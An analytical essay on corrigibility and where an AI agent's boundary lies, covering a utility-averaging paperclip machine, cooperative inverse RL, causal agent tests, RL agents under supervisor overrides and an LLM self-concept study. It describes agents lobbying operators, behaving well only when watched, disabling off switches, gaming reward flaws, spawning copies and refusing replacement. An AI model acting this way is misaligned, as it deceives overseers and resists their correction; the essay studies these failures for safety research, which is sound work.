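| Carry on | 1000 paperclips | 500 paperclips, 500 staples | 1000 paperclips | 500 paperclips, 500 staples |
| Lobby | 950 paperclips | 450 paperclips, 500 staples | 450 paperclips, 500 staples | 950 paperclips |

Garrabrant and his co-authors leave probabilities for future work, so we have to add our own. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0 for the four columns fit the example. Carrying on has the same odds as keeping the goal did for the machine whose acts work nine times in ten, so with equal weights it is again worth 1175. A world with 450 paperclips and 500 staples has an aggregate utility of (450 + 5000)/2 = 2725, so lobbying is worth

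0.1 × 950 + 0.9 × 2725 = 2547.5

The machine lobbies, and would do so even if it lost all 500 paperclips it has already made by lobbying, because lobbying would still be worth 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 2500 = 2300. A fixed-utility paperclip-maker would value carrying on at 950 and lobbying at 500, so it would leave the operators alone or lobby them to keep the old goal.

This model contains everything the machine needs to make its decision, and it meets the earlier conditions for maximising expected utility. Each cell records which goal the operators install, and we can do the calculation without knowing where that goal came from. Similarly, a farmer's income depends on the weather, but we can describe a farmer who maximises expected income without counting the weather as part of the farmer.

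So Goldstein's machine can be a utility maximiser with its operators entirely outside its boundary. This description is complete and consistent. The machine manipulates people, but that is a fault in the machine, and moving the boundary won't correct it.

### Moving the operators inside

Suppose the resulting world is f(x, y, z), where x is the machine's act, y is the operators' response, and z is everything else. If the machine is the agent, the rows of the table are the values of x and the columns are the pairs (y, z). If the machine and its operators are one agent, the rows are the pairs (x, y) and the columns are the values of z. The function f is the same in both tables. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving y into the agent "internalizing" and moving it out "externalizing".

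They call the machine in the smaller frame a subagent of the joint agent, much as a sales department is a subagent of a corporation. We could also swap the rows and columns of the first table and treat the operators as the agent, with the machine as part of their environment. All of these choices of agent are equally valid mathematically.

In the lobbying example, nothing outside the joint agent affects the result, so its table has a single column. It has eight rows, one for each pairing of an act with a response, but several of them lead to the same world. Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows with identical entries as the same act, so we can delete the duplicates, which leaves four rows.

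| Joint act | Result | Aggregate utility |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on, keep the paperclip goal | 1000 paperclips | 1000 |
| Carry on, install the staple goal | 500 paperclips, 500 staples | 2750 |
| Lobby, keep the paperclip goal | 950 paperclips | 950 |
| Lobby, install the staple goal | 450 paperclips, 500 staples | 2725 |

The joint agent installs the staple goal and doesn't lobby, because it has no reason to spend 50 paperclips persuading itself to do something it can do directly. But lobbying looks pointless only because, in this model, a single chooser decides what the operators will say. The actual operators are still far more likely to agree if the machine lobbies them, and lobbying still gains the actual machine 1372.5 utils.

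The table also assumes that the operators care about the machine's aggregate utility, but they may value the items differently. If they still want paperclips, the joint agent's best act gives them 500 paperclips when they could have had 1000. We can describe any group of people and machines as one agent, but we can use that description to predict what they will do only if they act on a common objective.

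Designers who want to stop the lobbying could instead build a machine that can't lobby, which removes the second row of the original table and leaves the operators outside the agent's boundary. Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation committing. They also define assuming, which removes columns. The sub-agents in Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown proposal do something similar when one plans as if the button will be pressed and the other as if it won't.

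### A game with one objective

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human and a robot with a common objective. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from how they behave. In the cooperative version, the human and the robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward. This reward depends on a parameter θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot aims to maximise this reward, whatever it turns out to be.

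In the main example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are then worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the human loses 0.02 by making one of each. But if the robot takes one of each as a sign that the human values both items about equally, it will make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it sees two staples, it will make 90 staples, which are worth only 45.9. The human should therefore make one of each, accepting the small loss to inform the robot.

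In the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, making two staples followed by 90 more, worth 92(1 − θ), is as good as making one of each followed by 50 of each, worth 51.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this kind of teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot inferred the reward from a demonstration and then acted alone. It did better after demonstrations designed to inform it than after demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible. An earlier model by Fern and others treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a model can represent the human's reason to teach only if it includes the human as a decision-maker.

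They then prove that any such game can be reduced to a problem with one decision-maker. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of θ. The human, who knows the true value, takes the action the rule assigns to it. For any pair of strategies in the original game, the coordinator has a strategy that earns the same total reward. So the robot can play its part in a best pair of strategies by tracking only the current state of the world and its own beliefs about θ.

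This is the clearest case of a model that puts humans inside the agent, and it relies on strong assumptions:

- The human and the robot have exactly the same objective.
- They can agree on their strategies before the human learns θ, and both then follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the result may help to train people to be better teachers.
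- θ never changes. The robot can learn more about what the human wants, but the human can't come to want something else.

The last assumption excludes the problem that Goldstein's machine was meant to solve. The robot has one objective throughout, so it has no later self with a different utility function to include in an average. The model also excludes persuasion, because nothing the robot does can alter θ. If a real robot of this kind persuaded its operators to want staples, it would interpret their new request as evidence that they had always preferred staples.

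The reduction also takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the number of options the coordinator must consider at each step grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With three actions for each player and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 options. The paper adds that the solution is optimal only if the human always picks the best action.

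The reader who raised the question of boundaries also asked how the averaging proposal compares with this model, and Goldstein replied that he planned to make the comparison. His draft does discuss the general approach of building machines that maximise human utility while uncertain what it is. He objects that if we could give a machine that goal, AI safety would be nearly solved whether or not the machine was corrigible. His own method is meant to work with any initial goal. That makes it unsuitable for a joint model, because a machine with an arbitrary goal usually won't share its operators' objective.

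### A causal test for agents

If we can draw the boundary in either place, an experiment might show where it really lies. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes such a test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

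"Discovering Agents" illustrates the test with a mouse that can go left or right over ice. The mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If we change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse time to learn this, it will start going left.

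The test makes such changes one at a time, holding everything else fixed, and records which parts of the system adjust. It also separates what an agent values from what is merely useful to it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so it values its position only as a means of getting the cheese. The test assigns decisions to the same agent when they serve the same ultimate values. Kenton and colleagues prove that it identifies all the agents correctly under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always respond optimally to the changes.

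The paperclip machine passes the test easily. It lobbies when lobbying raises the chance of a switch to 90%, but it would stop if lobbying had no effect, because it would be giving up 50 paperclips for nothing. Lobbying is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 12.7%. The operators are agents too, since they would refuse to install the staple goal if they learned that it would make the machine produce nothing. If the operators and the machine have different goals, they are two agents under this test, and the humans are outside the machine.

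The method gives a different answer when the human and the robot want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues applied it to the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had described, and it assigned every human and robot decision to a single agent. They regard this as an error, which arises because they assume that separate agents don't share a utility. They hope to remove that assumption by also considering what each player knows when it acts. Still, the result shows that a common objective alone is enough for the method to include the human in the agent.

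Another example in *Discovering Agents* shows how a diagram can leave out influence over people. Systems that recommend content may push users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views click more predictably. Everitt, who also co-wrote the paper, had earlier proposed, with other colleagues, rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In their diagram, the system had no incentive to change anyone's mind. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from data about how past users reacted to what they saw. If people reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks and the system would recommend different things. By the causal test, the system may therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram doesn't show it.

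### Does the answer depend on the observer?

The causal test can't settle the boundary by itself because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, somebody has to choose which variables to measure. If we leave one of an agent's decisions out of the model, the test will label whatever that decision directly affects as a decision instead. Whether something counts as a decision or a utility therefore depends on how we describe the system.

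In their account, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. A thermostat isn't an agent on its own, because it wouldn't adapt if we rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same applies to a trained machine whose behaviour no longer changes. In this way, humans could end up inside the boundary of a simple machine, but as its designers rather than as the people it takes orders from.

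*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test on similar grounds. It objects that the test finds an agent in the mouse example if the model includes extra variables for how each part of the system works, but finds none if the model omits them, even though the two models are essentially the same. It proposes measuring goal-directedness on a continuous scale in ordinary causal models, which avoids sorting everything into agents and non-agents.

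*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the broader claim that whether any system is an agent depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of arbitrary commitments made by the observer. It argues that each of four properties agents are supposed to have depends on such a frame. One is individuality, and the paper claims that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. Another is being the source of one's own actions. The paper supports these claims with conceptual arguments, not experiments.

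The claim that the agent's boundary is arbitrary fits the mathematics of Cartesian frames, which allows us to move the operators in and out of the agent as we like. But "arbitrary" is too strong once we have a particular question to answer. Both tables for the paperclip machine give the same world for each combination of acts. To work out whether the machine will lobby, though, we need the table in which the machine and the operators choose separately, because the joint table treats their choices as a single choice.

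### When a supervisor overrides the machine

So far the boundary has been part of an observer's description, which has no effect on the machine, but a boundary built into how a machine learns can change its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this kind of learning when a supervisor sometimes replaces the action the machine has chosen.

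In the main experiment, the machine can do a task in a simulation or in reality. It can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in how the reward is calculated.

| | Complete the task | Exploit the flaw | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| In reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

If the machine chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort the real task. 10% of the time, the machine gets the setting it didn't choose, so that it experiences both.

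Langlois and Everitt trained four learning algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm learned the same strategy in all 100 of its runs. We can calculate each strategy's average reward from the rules.

| Algorithm | Setting it picks | What it tries in simulation | What it tries in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
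| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies evaluate a whole policy by the total reward it earns, so they take every effect of the supervisor into account. The resulting machine behaves well in the simulation so that it can cheat in reality. Q-learning evaluates each action by what happens when that action is carried out, and assumes that it will be free to take the best action next. It never counts the supervisor's override against the action it chose, so it keeps trying to exploit the flaw where the supervisor can see it. Virtual Sarsa does the same, for similar reasons. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it avoids reality and cheats in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the two algorithms with the lowest reward may be the most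 desirable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Two further experiments show the drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor might stop the machine from moving unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the machine could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Each algorithm either took account of changes to its actions or ignored them, whether the supervisor or the whisky caused them.

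The designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing where to draw the agent's boundary. If they record the action Q-learning selected instead of the action that was carried out, Q-learning treats the effect of the whisky as part of how the world responds and learns not to drink. They can still treat the supervisor's interruption as a change to the machine's action, which Q-learning ignores. This works only when the change depends on the action the machine chose at that moment, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the machine's whole strategy, as in the simulation experiment.

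We could apply the same idea to the paperclip machine. Suppose its designers make it evaluate lobbying as if the chance of a switch would stay at 0.1. Lobbying is then worth 0.9 × 950 + 0.1 × 2725 = 1127.5, which is less than the 1175 it gets by carrying on, so it doesn't lobby. The operators are still outside the machine, but the machine ignores its influence on them. It would also ignore accidental influence, such as sending a report that would mislead the operators into installing the wrong goal.

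### Choosing a boundary for a purpose

The agent's boundary therefore does not have to include humans. We can model Goldstein's machine as a utility maximiser without counting humans as part of it. A model that does count them describes this machine correctly only if the humans share its objective and act on a common plan.

Including people is useful for other purposes. A joint model gives an upper limit on what a human and a machine could achieve together, which we can use to measure how much they lose by failing to coordinate. It also helps designers decide how people should give instructions, since the best demonstration for a learning robot may not be the most efficient way to do the task. And it suits a group that already acts as a unit, such as a company that has adopted a plan its departments will carry out. In each case, the model has to leave out disagreement and persuasion between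 the members, which we most need to study when a machine may manipulate its operators.

Nor do we need to put people inside the machine's boundary to make it take their interests into account. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, model a robot and several humans as separate players. The humans' goals can change, and the robot doesn't try to find out what they are. It tries to increase the humans' power, which is roughly the number of different goals they could achieve if they wanted to. For one person, the measure is

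W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all goals g the person might have. V(g) is the probability that they would achieve g if they pursued it, and ζ is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power.

If ζ is 2 and the operators could get either paperclips or staples by asking, they have 1 bit of power. If the machine pressured them so heavily that they ended up with staples nine times in ten, whichever they wanted, their power would fall to log₂(0.9² + 0.1²), or about −0.29 bits. A machine with Heitzig and Potham's objective would have a reason not to do this. It would also gain nothing merely by getting the operators to want staples, because the measure covers every goal they might have, regardless of which one they actually have.

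For the same reason, the measure wouldn't discourage the machine from changing what people want, as long as they could still get whatever they asked for. The machine also has to estimate how people make decisions, including how rational they are and what they expect of one another, and a mistake there could lead it to misjudge their power. Heitzig and Potham have examined the objective only in simple situations, and they cautiously suggest that it might be safer than maximising a utility function directly.

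## What the agent must take itself to be

The reader who asked Goldstein about boundaries also suspected that his machine would need a contrived idea of itself. The paperclip machine accepts the staple goal only if it counts the staple-maker as itself, and it isn't obvious that it should. *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests an opposite view, that changing an agent's goal amounts to shutting the agent down and replacing it with a different one. A machine that held this view would see no later self in the staple state. It would give all the weight to its present self, value switching at 500, and refuse.

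### The least the rule needs

Pettigrew defines U_{s,i} as "your" utility function at time i in state s, so the average includes only selves that count as you. This is rarely a problem for people, because each of us has one body that lasts a lifetime. Goldstein assumes without argument that the later paperclip-maker and the staple-maker are two possible futures of the same AI.

The rule requires a relation that specifies, for each state, which later systems are the agent's successors. It doesn't require the agent to have any other concept of itself. The agent could have no memories, no feelings about its future and no need for the word "I". For example, its designers could define its successor as whatever program runs on its computer after the operators install a new utility function. The agent would then look up that program's utility function and average it with its own.

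This relation strongly affects the machine's preferences. It is the only reason that 500 staples added nothing to the aggregate utility when the operators' second machine made them, but raised it from 500 to 2750 when our machine made them after a switch.

A successor relation that requires the same goal is too narrow, because it gives us the fixed-utility machine again. One that counts every program the machine starts is too broad, because the machine can then raise its average without changing its goal or doing any extra work. Suppose it keeps making paperclips but also starts a small program that only assigns 20,000 utils to every possible world. The average over the present self, the later paperclip-maker and the new program is (1000 + 1000 + 20,000)/3, or about 7333. The designers could count only programs that the operators install, but then the machine would have a reason to persuade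 the operators to install more of them.

### A person as a group of selves

Pettigrew's concept of a person is much richer than this. He describes the present self as something like the holder of an office, who received the power to decide from an earlier self, will hand it on to a later one, and meanwhile decides for all of the person's selves. He doesn't claim the idea is new. On some readings, the Buddhist doctrine of no-self denies that anyone is a single unchanging individual. David Hume made a similar claim, and the feminist philosophers Jean Grimshaw and Seyla Benhabib criticised theories of autonomy for assuming such an individual.

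An office-holder has duties to the group, and Pettigrew thinks these can include duties to past selves. His example is Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but now wants to study physics. Pettigrew argues that if her younger selves stayed at home to study while their friends went bowling, and did so only to give her a choice later, she has benefited from their sacrifice and owes their wishes some weight. The philosopher Richard Brandt, by contrast, thought it would be strange to decide anything partly by what one wanted ten years ago.

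A machine with this self-concept might be harder to correct. The paperclip-maker gives up 500 paperclips when it lets the operators install the staple goal. If the staple-maker owes the paperclip-maker something in return, it should make some paperclips, which is what the operators wanted to stop. Goldstein avoids the problem by assuming that later selves give earlier ones no weight. A bare successor relation allows this assumption because it carries no duties in either direction.

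Comparing my later selves to a group of people also leads to a dilemma. If they are like other people, it is unclear why they should have a stronger claim on me than strangers whom my choice affects just as much. If they have that claim because they are me, the comparison doesn't explain it.

The shared memories, beliefs and traits that Parfit used to justify discounting offer a way out. He called this link psychological connectedness, and thought it often matters more than personal identity. As Pettigrew presents the view, when we wonder whether we will survive some calamity, we care less about whether the same enduring person exists afterwards than about whether someone closely connected to us does. Parfit thought promises work similarly. Pyotr's wife could reasonably believe that Pyotr, as a middle-aged conservative, cannot release her from a promise she made to him as a young idealist.

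Connectedness comes in degrees, so it suits a rule that uses weights. But Pettigrew distinguishes connections of memory and belief from connections of value, and operators who edit a machine can break one kind while preserving the other. The staple-maker may keep every record and skill the paperclip-maker had while sharing none of its values. If shared values determine the weights, the machine gives the least weight to successors whose values differ most from its own, so it resists the largest corrections most. Designers could measure connectedness by memory alone, but then it would no longer protect against sweetened goals.

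### Selves with no special claim

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your present state of mind. This view gives personal identity a smaller role than Parfit's theory does. Hedden adds that your beliefs about what you will want at other times should affect you in the same way as your beliefs about what other people want.

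One argument for the view comes from puzzles about duplication. Suppose a machine scans you, destroys your body and builds two exact replicas elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether either replica is you. It would be odd if the replicas had to settle that question before working out what to believe or do next.

On this view the staple-maker has no special claim on the paperclip-maker, which should take the staple-maker's utilities into account only if its own present values already give it a reason to. Averaging is still possible because, as Goldstein answered his reader, designers can give the machine the aggregate function as its present utility function from the start. The machine then cares about the satisfaction of a certain class of later programs, much as a person might care about the members of a club, and it needn't have any belief about which of them is the same agent as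 itself.

The best objection to time-slice rationality is that it makes ordinary prudence optional. On this view, someone who doesn't care about tomorrow's toothache makes no rational mistake by skipping the dentist, as long as their present preferences are coherent. Defenders can accept this and say that the person is unusual or unkind to a later self, but many people think the person is reasoning badly.

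Eleonora Viganò also treats a person's selves as distinct, but argues in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (2023) that they have moral claims on one another. In her view, a present self and a future self are different agents if the person's core principles change. The present self must preserve health, an adequate education, and anything else a later self would need to pursue any set of principles. A young athlete may train for a professional career, for instance, but should also get an education that leaves other careers open. A later self with different principles may abandon the earlier one's plans.

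This would forbid the averaging machine from binding the staple-maker to a plan that includes making paperclips, since Viganò would say that the staple-maker is entitled to its own goal. But her principles don't give the machine a reason to accept the switch. If it refuses, no staple-maker ever exists, so the machine has prevented nobody from pursuing their goal. Viganò argues that a self's position in time doesn't affect its moral worth, but this doesn't show that an agent must create a particular self.

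### Acting as one agent

Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit that a person has to be unified to act. A person may have conflicting desires but has only one body, so they must settle on one thing to do and treat some reasons as their own. They must also be unified over time, because most things worth doing take a while. Nobody can have a career or a friendship if they regard their future self as a stranger.

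If Korsgaard is right, every agent that carries out plans needs some relation to its later selves. The paperclip machine can't make 500 paperclips in an instant, so it has to rely on the program that will be running an hour from now. The idea of a successor therefore applies to any agent that carries out plans, not only to machines that change their goals.

But her argument supports unity only with successors that continue the plan. A fixed-utility paperclip-maker has this unity completely, which gives it a reason to reject the staple goal. A related theory, resolute choice, tells people to adopt the plan that best serves their present preferences and then stick to it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, objects that someone who had planned their whole life could then never rationally form a new preference and act on it. Separate people can also complete a long project together,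 as when some masons start a cathedral and others finish it.

Natalie Gold's account starts from this kind of cooperation. She treats a person as a team of selves over time, in which each self asks "What should we do?" and then does its part. Pettigrew describes a case where this could help. At 1 p.m. he most wants to spend five minutes on social media, and he would rather stay offline than spend thirty. But he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. By 1:31 he will agree with his 1 p.m. self again. If he simply predicts what he will do, he should stay offline, which is only his second choice. If his selves act as a team, he can log on, and his 1:05 self will log off because that is its part in the team's plan.

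It is hard to say why the 1:05 self should think as a member of the team when it would prefer to stay online, or what the team wants. In this example the selves before and after the temptation agree, so it is natural to side with them. As Pettigrew points out, people are less inclined to favour the earlier preferences when the change lasts, as it does for many new parents. The paperclip-maker and the staple-maker have no common objective until somebody chooses weights for them. If the staple-maker felt bound by a joint plan, it would keep making some paperclips, so team loyalty would serve the operators badly. Averaging, by contrast, only requires the earlier self to take the later one into account.

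Some philosophers would leave out the 1:05 self because they think its wish comes from a passing urge and not from the person's true self. Pettigrew says something similar about Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Bill's values may not have changed, and he may only feel tempted to act against them. A machine's designers also need to exclude some goals, such as one that an intruder installs, but they can decide which to exclude by checking who changed the goal, without a theory of the machine's true nature.

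### An agent that thinks it is unfinished

Yudkowsky described a quite different self-concept under the name "the hard problem of corrigibility". He wanted an agent that thinks about itself the way its programmers do. It would regard itself as incomplete, accept that its design may contain mistakes, and welcome outside efforts to correct them. If its calculations favoured some drastic action, it would suspect the calculations and ask before acting. It would recognise that it might even be wrong about how its programmers would correct it. He hoped these attitudes followed from a fairly simple principle, so that designers could build them in without first writing down everything people value.

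An averaging machine accepts the staple goal because 2750 is more than 1000, not because it thinks that wanting paperclips may have been a mistake. With equal weights, it would destroy all 500 of its paperclips to get the 10-util staple goal. Yudkowsky's agent would treat that conclusion as a reason to check with its operators, who may have typed 10 when they meant 1. Because it thinks its current goal might be an error, it would also let people replace that goal with one that gives 1 util per staple, which the averaging machine turns down.

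Ordinary uncertainty about goals doesn't produce this attitude. An agent that is unsure which utility function is correct will consult its operators until it thinks it has learned everything they know, and then it has no further reason to defer to them. Yudkowsky's agent must also allow that its way of learning from people could be faulty.

Such an agent doesn't need a successor relation, because it can accept a correction without counting the corrected system as itself or valuing what that system will achieve. But it does need to know which outsiders are entitled to correct it, since an intruder also wants to change it. The larger difficulty is that Yudkowsky described an attitude but gave no decision rule that would produce it. An agent that doubts all its calculations must also doubt the one that tells it when to ask for help, and it eventually has to act on one of them.

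### Counting copies

If a machine averages utility over its present and future selves, its successor relation must also settle how to count copies. Suppose the machine can carry on as it is, with one successor. Its present self and its successor both assign 10 to that outcome. It can also replace itself with nine easily pleased copies. Its present self assigns 4 to that outcome, and each copy assigns 20. The average for replacement depends on whether the copies count as nine successors or one.

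| | Carry on | Make nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every self counts equally | 10 | (4 + 9 × 20)/10 = 18.4 |
| Every time counts equally | 10 | (4 + 20)/2 = 12 |
| The copies don't count | 10 | 4 |

The machine makes the copies under either rule that counts them and refuses under the third. Expected-utility theory can't determine which rule it should use, because a machine following any of the three would satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

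Theories of personal identity don't settle the matter either. Parfit thought that dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, because each of them would have the connections that matter. This is a reason to count the copies, but it leaves open whether nine of them should count nine times as much as one. Robert Nozick held that a later person is me only if he continues me more closely than anyone else does. If the nine copies are exact equals, none of them is the closest, so none counts and the average is 4. But if one of them runs on the original computer, it may be the closest, which would raise the average to 12, and it seems implausible that the choice of computer matters so much.

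If every self counted separately, a machine could reduce its present self's weight by making copies, which gives designers a practical reason to avoid counting that way. Suppose each successor has c times the present self's weight, where c measures how closely the two are connected. Replacing itself with one easily pleased successor is worth more than 10 to the machine only if c is above 0.6, but with nine such successors c only has to be above 1/15.

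Copying can also upset weights that designers have carefully balanced. The paperclip machine was indifferent about switching to the 10-util staple goal when its present self had eight times the weight of the staple-maker. Suppose two staple-makers now make the same 500 staples between them. Each assigns 5000 to the result, since it scores the whole world, not just its own output. If each has an eighth of the present self's weight, switching is worth 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 5000 = 1400, although the number of staples hasn't changed. If the two staple-makers share one successor's weight, switching is still worth 1000.

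The question is already practical for large language models, because companies run many conversations with one model at the same time. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several things that "I" could refer to when such a model produces the word: the network with its trained parameters, the running process, all the copies running at once, the copy serving one user, or a single conversation together with the saved state that lets it continue.

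*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses whether each conversation would have its own mind or whether a character that the model produces across conversations could have a single mind. The main objection to a shared mind is that nothing connects the conversations psychologically. On the other hand, separate minds would begin and end with each conversation while the underlying machinery carried on. An averaging machine built this way would have nine successors if each conversation had its own mind, but only one if they shared a mind.

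### Telling a language model what it is

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's description of itself affects its attitude to being changed. They took five openly available models and trained a separate version of each on one of five self-concepts, in which the model is its parameters, its running process, its whole family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. The 1,200 short training dialogues for each self-concept stated what "I" referred to and what would end it, but expressed no wishes about what should happen.

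The researchers then described situations in which a maintainer asked the model to approve or decline a proposal. For most questions they collected 64 answers from each version. The table gives averages over the five models. Its first results column shows how many percentage points more often than the original model a version refused to let the maintainer end or replace the thing it had learned it was.

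| Self-concept | Extra refusals | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts an identical replacement | Approves an unneeded copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | under 1% | 47% | 15% |
| Parameters | +45 | 70% | 74% | 53% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 24% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 45% |

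The models mostly became more protective of one thing without becoming more protective in general. Models that had learned they were a family are the closest to Goldstein's machine, because they were trained on the claim that changes to one member left them unchanged. They refused changes to their goal, preferences, parameters and running process 17 to 35 points less often than the original models did, but they were more likely to refuse when the maintainer proposed to retire the whole family. A broad successor relation may therefore make a model easier to edit but harder to discontinue.

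What a model takes itself to be may also affect how it builds its successor. Hao and Ho let each version of a model choose whether to train a more capable successor as its own continuation, as an independent system under its authority, or as a system that followed the operator. The original models chose continuation 4% of the time, while versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose it 43 to 48% of the time.

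The models were answering questions about imagined situations and had no power to act on their answers. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so chance differences in training may account for some of the results. One of the five original models declined to answer most questions about itself. It gave a decision in only 9 of 64 trials about replacing its parameters, and the researchers left the other trials out of the rate, so the comparison for that model rests on very little data. The training dialogues also described certain changes as the end of the model. Ordinary writing usually treats endings as bad, which could explain many of the refusals even if the models have no lasting concern for a self.

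### Is the self-concept contrived?

A machine with one successor at a time needs the idea that an agent can change its goals and remain the same agent. People use this idea constantly. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child thinks of the devoted parent they may become as themselves, even though that parent will want different things. We hold converts to the debts they ran up before their conversion, and a company that switches from making paperclips to making staples still has to honour its contracts.

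People have no settled practice for copies, or for side programs that exist only to report satisfaction. A rule for those cases will be contrived in that somebody has to invent it, and designers will choose it because it makes the machine easier to correct. The machine can follow such a rule without believing anything false about itself. For example, it could split one successor's weight among nine copies without having an opinion on whether any of them is really the same agent.

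## When the agent is part of the world it models

Most of the calculations so far have treated the machine as if it were outside its world, picking a row from a table. A real machine is part of the same world as its paperclips, and its operators can open it up.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He watches a screen, presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she differs from Alexei in four ways:

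- She has no well-defined channels through which she acts and observes.
- She is smaller than her world, so she can't store a full model of it.
- She can think about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything else, so the world can alter or break them.

The standard theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more probability, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

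The averaging rule also suits Alexei better than Emmy. It assumes the agent can list the possible states, including its own future utility functions, and can work out how likely each is if it performs a given act. Any embedded agent will find this hard, but some difficulties are worse for an averaging machine than for one with a fixed goal.

### Which part of the machine is its utility function?

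A machine contains only memory and mechanism, and no law of physics marks part of it as a utility function. Its designers could set aside a place in its memory and count whatever function is stored there as the machine's utility function.

Another way to identify a machine's utility function is to choose the one that best explains its behaviour. This works even if the machine's memory contains no record of the function. But behaviour doesn't reveal the function's scale, so it can't settle whether a staple-maker assigns 500 staples a utility of 500 or 5000.

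Another possibility is to go by the purpose for which somebody chose the program. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define the best embedded agent in this way. They treat the agent at time t as a string of bits, π_t, and let the environment compute everything that happens, including what the agent turns into. The value of a history is

V(π_{<t}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) × [γ_t × u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})]

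The sum runs over everything the agent might be at time t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces each possibility. The function u gives the utility of the history so far, and γ_t discounts later times. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those short enough for its programmers to write.

One of Orseau and Ring's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the agent, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. The best initial program is the one expected to preserve this pattern longest. They point out that the program doesn't have to represent the utility function, so someone who searched its memory for a goal might not find one.

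If we define the agent by its purpose, an edit by the operators is just another event in the environment. The utility function u stays the same, so the machine has no second one to average with it.

The choice between these methods affects how an averaging machine ranks outcomes. Suppose the operators write the staple goal into the machine's memory, but its planning program still uses an old copy of the paperclip goal. The machine then makes another 500 paperclips, for a total of 1000. If we go by the record, the later self is a staple-maker that assigns 0 to this world, and the equally weighted average is 500. If we go by behaviour, the later self is still a paperclip-maker, and the average is 1000. A machine that goes by the record would therefore give up almost 500 paperclips to avoid the faulty edit, while one that goes by behaviour would give up none.

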